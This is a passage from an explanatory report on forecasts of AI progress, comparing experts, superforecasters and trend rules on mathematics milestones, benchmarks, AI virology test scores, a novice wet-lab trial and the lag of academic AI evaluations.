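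These are the views of prominent people whom journalists and companies chose to quote, so they may not represent the field. As a wider measure, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some use of AI by late November, according to Quanta Magazine. The true share is probably higher, because some authors hide their use. But mathematicians can use AI for routine work and still doubt that it can solve a great problem. Howlett (2026) reported on 19 May, in *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery*, that hardly anyone was trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Tao himself had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

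### How long companies and rivals stay ahead

Outsiders can rarely tell how long a company has had a model before releasing it. The clearest case is OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which Epoch AI lists as announced on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. The full gap was longer, since OpenAI must have had the model before it announced the results.

Most of the models that Epoch lists, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, were announced and released on the same day, so these dates don't show how long the models had been used internally. The timeline on Lean's website, for instance, records that OpenAI had used GPT-5.5 internally to find a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before certain patterns become unavoidable. Anyone who dated the model's abilities from its release on 23 April 2026 would have dated them too late, though it is unclear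 by how much.

Less than a month after that release, OpenAI announced the unit distance result, again from a model that the public could not use. The dates don't show how much better this model was than GPT-5.5, which could perhaps have found the same counterexample with enough attempts.

Rivals take longer to match a model than to check a proof. In 2026, the best *open-weight* models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed models on average, with a gap of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months.

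Both averages leave out the time a model spends inside the company before release. The whole delay can be estimated for o3, which scores 147.3 on Epoch's index. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148.2 when it came out on 27 January 2026, nine months after o3's release but 13 months after o3's announcement. The scores are uncertain by several points, so another open-weight model may have matched o3 earlier.

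The leading companies are closer to one another. In September Buckmaster and Alpöge were only slightly behind OpenAI on fluid equations, and on 20 November they announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Their work built on a programme that two other mathematicians had started, so they had not simply copied OpenAI.

Published ideas may have helped Anthropic with the Riemann hypothesis too. The first entry in Alpöge's timeline is a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, and the generalised hypothesis followed 41 days later. The timeline does not prove that he needed OpenAI's result. But he already had a strong model, and a mathematician limited to open-weight models would probably have found the same published result much harder to use.

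## Forecasts of AI progress by experts and skilled forecasters, 2022 to 2026

Forecasting tournaments and panels can measure how wrong a typical expert was about AI, because participants write down their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. The remarks of prominent mathematicians show only when particular people changed their minds. Several tournaments and panels have compared AI specialists with *superforecasters*, people who forecast very accurately in earlier tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. If being close to the frontier helps, the specialists should forecast AI progress more accurately.

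### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war, made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* summarises the institute's report scoring the forecasts on those questions.

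Four of the answers concerned what AI could do. Three were scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI models, and the fourth was gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual result.

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
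|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the specialists gave each of the four results a higher probability than the superforecasters did. If the results had been independent, the specialists' forecasts would have made all four together about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' forecasts did. But all four depended on the same advances in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four, and the specialists' advantage is less certain than that ratio suggests.

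The specialists may also have done better because people expect more from a technology they work on. The forecasts of climate technology in the same tournament fit this explanation. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did, and superforecasters expected 32 times as much. Such optimism makes forecasts more accurate when a technology advances quickly, but less accurate when it stalls. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

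An earlier experiment gives better evidence that closeness to the field helps, because it followed forecasters over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of research on AI forecasts, describes how Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Machine learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year the researchers had improved, while the superforecasters still underestimated it. But the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was among the best calibrated, along with Steinhardt himself, so people could evidently forecast the scores well without working in the field.

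### The expert panel

In June 2025 the same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects new forecasts roughly every month. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and technical staff at leading AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). They receive about $2,000 a year, with prizes for accuracy. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the superforecasters who answered the same questions spent a median of 90 minutes.

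Most of these experts are outsiders to the leading AI projects. Only about 15% of the panel works in industry, and policy researchers are the largest group, at 35%. Yet Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, though perhaps few of the industry staff had seen a leading company's unreleased results. The heads of the leading companies do see such results, and they expected AI to reach or exceed human level between 2026 and 2029. The average panellist gave a 23% chance to a broadly similar scenario by 2030. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, and the company heads have money at stake.

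Most of the panel's questions run to 2027, 2030 or 2040, so the evidence on its accuracy consists of a few early results.

| Question | Asked | Experts' median forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem? | August to September 2025 | 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September 2026 |
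| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | November to December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| When will AI beat superforecasters on the benchmark ForecastBench? | By February 2026 | 2030 | About level by July 2026 |
| Longest task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | April to May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |

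The odds on a Millennium Prize Problem come from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey of 277 experts and 58 superforecasters. The two groups mostly gave similar answers. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem a week short of a year after the survey closed. The experts had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 10%, which implies about 4% for that first year if the chance is spread evenly. Still, one unlikely event is weak evidence of bad forecasting, and the experts disagreed widely about the chance by 2030, which a quarter of them put at 50% or more and another quarter at 10% or less.

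Some of the forecasts were low because of the prize rules, which require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award. Many of the more sceptical forecasters thought this made 2027 almost impossible. But the question required only a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, that someone had found a solution.

The more confident forecasters often cited the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who had said publicly in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Sceptics dismissed such statements as corporate talk, and one cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June that AI was very far from producing anything serious on the problems. The solution came from a rival company after about 20 months, slightly later than the DeepMind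 estimate.

Knowledge of fluid equations would also have helped, and a panellist who knew a great deal about language models could have lacked it. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI and its closest competitors relied heavily on a method developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. By 2023 those two had solved a version of a related problem without AI.

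The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from GPT-5.2's score of 33% that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But the set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out below the post. When the panel answered, the four best models had solved one problem each, and three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved five, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The experts' forecast for 2026 was still too low, because the question counts the highest score, but it's hard to conclude that AI made five years of progress in a few weeks.

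By 2026 superforecasters were no longer consistently more cautious than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compared forecasts from summer 2025 and spring 2026 of how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed about half the gap. Superforecasters expected AI to succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than experts expected.

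### People who follow AI closely

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers for forecasts about AI in 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Few groups outside the AI companies would be more inclined to expect rapid progress.

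| Question | Value when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
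| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Participants forecast two of the five benchmarks almost exactly and overestimated one. They did worse on events outside the laboratory. They put revenue at about half its true level and predicted that three times as many Americans would be worried about technology as actually were. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did. Participants could add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. 87% of these ranges contained it for RE-Bench, but only 58% did for revenue, so participants were overconfident about revenue.

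The survey had no comparison group of people who knew little about AI, so it can't show that familiarity improved the forecasts. People who expected machines to surpass workers by 2030 predicted benchmark results slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, though chance could explain the difference.

Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast of METR's time horizon for 2026 soon looked too low, came third in this survey. In January 2026 she also made ten forecasts about particular tasks. For each of five subjects, she named one task she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one she gave a 20% chance. She scored the forecasts on 13 August, with help from two AI models, in a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

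AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks. It had beaten a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old would, and it had solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad. It had probably also made a simple story-based game as good as the worst that people buy. It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, but it looked likely to make a coherent four-minute film by December. Of the harder tasks, AI had managed only the mathematics, and that was debatable. Cotra had asked for a paper good enough for a top journal. AI was now proving results of that quality, but other people doubted that it could write the paper. AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests.

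Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. A rough count barely supports this. Her probabilities imply five successes by the end of the year, or about three by 13 August at an even pace. There were four, a third more than expected, counting the probable success in the game and the debatable one in mathematics. Without those there were only two, and AI would seem to be behind her forecasts. Her estimate is therefore mostly a judgment about how close the unfinished tasks were to completion.

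### Stale starting points and underrated growth

A forecast can be too low because the forecaster starts from an old figure or because the forecaster expects too little growth. The two errors multiply:

result ÷ forecast = (true start ÷ assumed start) × (true growth ÷ expected growth).

The median revenue forecast in AI Digest's survey was too low both because the starting figure was out of date and because participants underestimated growth. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion, 1.36 times as much. The median forecast implied that revenue would rise to 3.4 times the figure participants saw, but it rose to 4.75 times the correct one, a multiple 1.40 times as large. Actual revenue was therefore 1.9 times the median forecast (1.36 × 1.40), and the outdated starting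 figure caused about half of the miss. With the right starting figure and the same expected growth, participants would have forecast about $22 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion.

FrontierMath is a clearer example of error caused by outdated information. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best known score rose from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high after it.

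In 2022, specialists knew more than superforecasters about the current state of AI, but not much more about how fast it was changing. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's figures for spending on AI training with Epoch AI's estimates. Superforecasters put current spending at $35 million, while experts and Epoch AI both put it at $60 million. Superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year and experts by 6% to 20%, compared with Epoch AI's 34% to 91%. Over three years, the superforecasters' lower growth rates would make their figure too low by a factor of two to five, in addition to the factor of 1.7 from their lower starting estimate. Epoch AI's rates are also estimates, and the "experts" in this comparison include people from other fields. But the pattern would explain why specialists did better in the tournament and still underestimated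 AI progress.

The panel's forecasts of the 80% time horizon also erred mainly by assuming too little growth. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best published figure was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at just over three hours. Anthropic must have had the model for some time by then, so the 1.5-hour figure was probably out of date when the survey opened.

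That accounts for only one doubling, which takes four to seven months at the rates METR had reported in January. Even from 1.5 hours, those rates would bring AI to eight-hour tasks between March and August 2027. Superforecasters said 2028 and experts said 2030. The experts' forecast for December 2026 implied a doubling about every seven months, which would reach eight hours by autumn 2027 if it continued. The experts' two medians are consistent only if progress was about to slow sharply. However, METR's rates are for tasks that AI completes half the time, and the length of tasks it completes 80% of the time may not grow at the same pace.

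### How the choice of questions affects the results

Organisers ask about things that are in doubt, so even good forecasters will make some large errors. Those errors should include both overestimates and underestimates. On AI's abilities, most were in the same direction, with SWE-bench Verified as an exception, so uncertainty alone is a poor explanation.

A preference for questions with clear answers could better explain the direction of the errors. Planned Obsolescence notes that Cotra chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI. Benchmarks have the same bias because a computer can usually mark them. Questions about weddings and office politics might have made the same forecasters look too optimistic. In January, people whose judgment Cotra respected had told her that her forecasts were probably somewhat too bullish.

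The choice of questions also affected the finding that specialists and superforecasters were equally accurate in 2022. Many of the 38 questions were about rare disasters that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster could score well on those by expecting little to happen, but that approach works poorly for forecasting AI.

### Simple trends as a rival to expertise

Individual specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute, even the median did not beat the trend rule.

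The Forecasting Research Institute later used a trend itself. It runs ForecastBench, on which AI systems and people put probabilities on future events. The benchmark uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between these probabilities and what happened (1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported in October 2025 that the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, a rate that would close the gap of 0.020 in about 15 months. The institute's fitted trend had models matching superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

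The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The date projected from the trend was slightly late, but it was much closer than the AI expert panel's median date of 2030 for AI to win. Superforecasters, who knew this subject best, had said 2028, which was also closer than the experts' date.

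Matching the human score is easier than beating it, though, and that score comes from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that improving machines were being compared with a fixed human score. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but the institute concedes that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) adds that many superforecasters who expected an early win for AI also thought it would mean little. They pointed out that many questions were about weather, sport and share prices, where quick access to data matters more than judgment.

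Extrapolating from trends also helped in the AI Digest survey. Epoch AI read the reasons people gave for their Cybench forecasts, which were 20 points too low. Some had not extrapolated from existing scores and had said only that the benchmark looked hard, much as Yudkowsky would have predicted. Others had expected companies not to publish high scores, because these would suggest that their models were good at hacking.

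Forecasts still depend heavily on which trend the forecaster extends, as the Millennium Prize question shows. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prizes began. If solutions continue to occur at random at that rate, the chance of another is 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The median expert's figures for AI were 10%, 20% and 60%, so the first two were close to a forecast based only on the human record. Many sceptical panellists cited that record, while the more confident ones cited AI's Olympiad gold medals and its rising scores on FrontierMath, which turned out to be the more useful trend.

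## A virology test that AI had already passed

When experts put low odds on AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem, AI had not publicly come close to solving one. In a survey about virology, however, most respondents predicted that AI would not reach a certain ability until after 2030. OpenAI had already announced, or was about to announce, a model that probably had that ability.

In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. The median answer was after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a nonprofit that tries to prevent pandemics,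 to compare AI with real teams, and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the top one.

SecureBio had built the test, which it calls the Virology Capabilities Test. Its paper, *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, describes how 68 specialists wrote questions from their own laboratory experience. SecureBio removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322. Virologists then answered questions chosen to suit their areas of expertise and averaged 22.1%. o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

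Each official answer is the consensus of a few experts, and individual experts were worse at identifying that consensus than the test's makers had expected. The low human average therefore doesn't mean that virologists are bad at their jobs. SecureBio thinks that AI models do well because they have absorbed the consensus from a vast amount of text.

The test's makers were also surprised by how long AI had been ahead. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first model to beat the median virologist, was released in February 2024, 14 months before SecureBio published any scores. SecureBio asked some of the virologists whether a model that matched them on such problems would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none of them were using a language model at work.

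### How much of the error respondents could have avoided

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Google releases the first model to beat the median virologist |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | The survey takes place |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announces o3 |
| 31 January 2025 | OpenAI publishes its models' scores on SecureBio virology questions |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 |
| April 2025 | SecureBio publishes its test results |

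Anyone who answered in February could have known that AI already beat the average human on questions like these. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, the safety report for a smaller model, gave scores on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. The older o1 model scored 59%, and every model in the chart beat the human average, which the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) later reported as 40%. OpenAI used single-answer multiple choice, so these percentages can't be compared with SecureBio's 22.1% and 43.8%.

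The system card did not compare AI with teams of virologists, but its results on a different test, about mistakes in laboratory protocols, suggested how much a team might gain. The median expert scored 42% on that test, and the experts' consensus scored 54%. With the same 12-point advantage on the virology questions, a team would score about 52%, which is less than o1. With twice that advantage, it would score 64%, only five points more than o1. OpenAI reported an 18% improvement from GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, to o1, so another five points looked like months of progress rather than years.

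A respondent who reasoned this way might have answered "mid-2026", about a year too late counting from o3's release. An answer of 2031 was more than five and a half years too late, so public information could have removed roughly four-fifths of the error. The rest was unavoidable, because nobody had yet compared AI with teams and outsiders could not see o3's score.

The four-fifths figure is a generous estimate. Respondents who answered before 31 January could not have read the system card, and those who read it would have found reasons for caution. For example, o3-mini scored no more than 23% on the protocol test, far below the median expert, and OpenAI concluded that its models could not yet replace hands-on laboratory skills.

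Only part of the mistake clearly came from an outdated estimate. Anyone who thought that AI still trailed the typical virologist was up to a year out of date. It is less certain whether AI could already match the best team during the survey. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* says the threshold had already been crossed, while the Forecasting Research Institute elsewhere places the achievement in the months after the survey. Some paying customers may have had a good enough model before the survey closed. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), dated 25 February, states that the company's new research tool ran on an early version of o3, though nobody appears to have tested that version against the teams. If AI reached the threshold only in April, the respondents' date was a forecasting error, but a very large one for an event two to four months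 away.

The wrong date also affected the experts' estimates of risk. Their median estimate of the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Most of them thought that was years away, so the 0.3% estimate applied to conditions that were ending or had already ended.

### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI could help beginners do laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The participants were 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks they worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. A random half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use AI.

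The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. These included o3, which had matched the top team of virologists. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, about two weeks before the study ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it. Before anyone knew the result, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

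| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The groups were so small that the differences could be due to chance, but when Parry and colleagues resampled the data, the order stayed the same more than three-quarters of the time.

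The virologists misjudged the beginners more than they misjudged AI. They expected more than four times as many people to succeed unaided as did, perhaps because the work had long been routine for them. But judging by the median estimates, they expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it. The superforecasters were closer on both success rates mainly because they better understood how hard the work is for a beginner.

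The trial is good evidence against a 27% success rate with AI, since four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. It is much weaker evidence against AI doubling a beginner's chances, because so few people in either group finished that the ratio between the two success rates could plausibly be anything from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. They had planned for much higher success rates, 19% without AI and 40% with it, so they too had overestimated the beginners.

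There were signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and finished one core task about six days sooner. Across all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

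Between the second week and the eighth, participants who had AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

### Why high scores did not become laboratory skill

The two forecasting studies are consistent if people underestimated how well AI would do on a test and overestimated what a good score would mean in practice. On the second point, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for a model released in late 2026, describes SecureBio's test as a measure of knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

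Beginners can do very well with AI when the task is a written test. In a study that Scale Labs ran with SecureBio and two universities, non-experts with AI outscored trained experts on several biology benchmarks. An expert wrote each question in SecureBio's virology test and supplied the relevant details, often with a picture. In the laboratory, people also had to notice what was going wrong, describe it to the AI and carry out its advice by hand. In the trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image.

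A lack of tacit knowledge, like that of the laser builders who could not work from published articles, does not explain the whole gap, because the AI models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with AI. For one core task, they examined a planning decision that people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis had suggested that 56 of the 77 people in the AI group got it right. The notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to use a plan that could have worked, and 12 people in the group completed the task.

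The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56). If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who planned correctly may also have been better at the practical work. Still, much of the difficulty came before the hands-on part.

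Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly written questions better. The trial therefore measured mid-2025 AI, and a researcher who helped run it notes that four new frontier models came out before it ended (METR, 2026).

### What has changed since the trial

Test scores have kept rising. In April 2026 SecureBio gave its virology test to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done. The scores are a weaker measure of practical ability now that models have beaten all the experts. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology benchmark tasks were no longer informative, although some hard ones still separated newer models from older ones.

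AI still has difficulty choosing what to do next in a real laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 points in real research projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge. However, the criteria reward agreement with one laboratory's decision, and another good scientist might have chosen differently.

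None of this replaces a new trial with beginners. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as a future step, and they thought these could show a larger benefit.

Forecasters seem to give test scores more weight than practical results when they estimate risk. In the first survey, the experts' median estimate of the annual risk rose fivefold if AI matched the top team on a written test. In the second, forecasters imagined a new trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded and 5% of those without it, and their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The surveys had different respondents and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so the comparison is rough. But the second group's starting estimate was 0.3% even though SecureBio had published o3's scores months earlier. Either they had not heard about the scores or they did not think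 the scores made an outbreak five times as likely.

After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. They also became much more cautious about how useful AI would be to beginners. For a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, their median forecast was that 7% of the people with AI would succeed, rising to 11% by 2030. In a group of 77, 7% would be only about one more person than succeeded in 2025. The forecasters gave these figures before the reanalysis showed how often bad advice had held people back, so the forecasts may be too low.

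## Academic studies that test outdated AI models

The trial with laboratory beginners tested models that were out of date by the time its results came out in 2026. Most academic studies of AI have the same problem. The *evaluation lag* of a study is the time from the release of the newest model tested to the study's publication. Medicine had long delays before AI, but the drug streptokinase did not change between 1973 and 1986, whereas an AI company may replace a model several times before anyone publishes a study of it.

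### How a result about one model becomes a belief about AI

Delay misleads readers only when the findings reach them without the name and age of the model tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates this with an invented clinical study of GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI released in July 2024. The table adds plausible dates to the example.

| Step | Date | Age of the model | What happens |
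|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | May 2025 | 10 months | Researchers pick GPT-4o mini because it is cheap |
| Experiment | July 2025 | 12 months | They ask it to diagnose written cases, without web search or other tools |
| Review | November 2025 | 16 months | They send the paper to a journal |
| Publication | May 2026 | 22 months | The journal publishes it, with the abstract "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" |
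| Headline | May 2026 | 22 months | A newspaper prints "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" |
| Citation | November 2026 | 28 months | A hospital's policy paper cites the abstract as evidence about current AI |

Everyone involved is honest. The researchers report what they found, the journalist shortens their abstract, and a doctor who reads the headline draws a reasonable conclusion from it. But by May 2026 that doctor could be using GPT-5.5, so an accurate result about a weak model from 2024 has become an outdated estimate of AI in general.

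Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes an Oxford University study which found that people who asked AI for health advice often got wrong answers, mostly because of how they put their questions. The participants had used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, but ChatGPT was running GPT-5.2 by the time the study made the news. Gringras and Salahshoor cite this study as one that did name its models. In such cases, other people leave out the names when they later summarise and cite the work.

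### How far behind the tested models are

To measure the problem, Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a free index of academic work, and found 112,303 candidate papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. An AI model then read the titles and abstracts and kept 18,574 papers that reported a numerical result from testing a named language model on a practical task. The audit first came out in May 2026, and a revision in September changed its figures, so older citations may not match the numbers here.

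For each paper, they calculated a gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

gap = score of the best model available on the test date − score of the best model tested.

The median paper was 10.45 points behind the frontier, among the 12,668 papers for which the gap could be calculated. That is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 142.0 on the same index, and Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 149.9. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over this period, so the median paper was roughly ten months behind.

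The gap also grew by about 4.07 points a year. Researchers moved to better models, but the models they tested improved only about two-thirds as fast as the frontier. The growth was uneven, with a median gap of 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. The 2024 dip probably reflects the popularity of GPT-4, which was the most commonly tested model that year and was still close to the frontier for much of it.

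These figures depend on a guess about when researchers ran their tests. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the audit could use gave a testing date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. If they assume a full year instead, the median gap falls to 3.83 points. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three months of progress. This may be because researchers usually run their tests closer to a year before publication, or because those careful enough to report a date also choose better models. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

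For readers who want to know what AI can do now, the test date matters less than how the tested model compares with the best one available when the paper comes out. Assuming the test took place on the day of publication gives a rough estimate of this difference, with a median gap of 14.84 points, or about 14 months of progress.

The audit's results depend heavily on another guess. Many researchers write only that they tested "ChatGPT", and the audit assumes they meant GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from June 2023. The full text of 189 of these papers named the actual model, and the assumption had made the gap too large in 119 of them and too small in none. If every unspecified "ChatGPT" was the best model ChatGPT offered at the time, the overall median gap falls to 2.21 points. Leaving out all papers with such a mention gives a median of 7.49. The typical paper is behind the frontier under every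 assumption, but the size of the gap is much less certain than two decimal places imply.

The audit also estimated that 52.5% of abstracts (range 47.3% to 57.9%) drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. An AI model classified the abstracts, and Gringras and Salahshoor corrected its count using 231 papers that they also coded themselves. The odds of such a general conclusion rose by about 23% a year, while the models being tested fell further behind.

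### Weaker versions and missing settings

A model's age is only one reason for a poor result. Gringras and Salahshoor call this reason *temporal lag*, meaning that better models had come out since the one tested. *Tier lag* occurs when researchers test a weaker model although the same company already offers a stronger one from the same family and period, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o is available. *Missing settings* means that researchers don't report how they ran the model, such as whether it could reason at length before answering or use tools like web search. The invented clinical study has all three problems.

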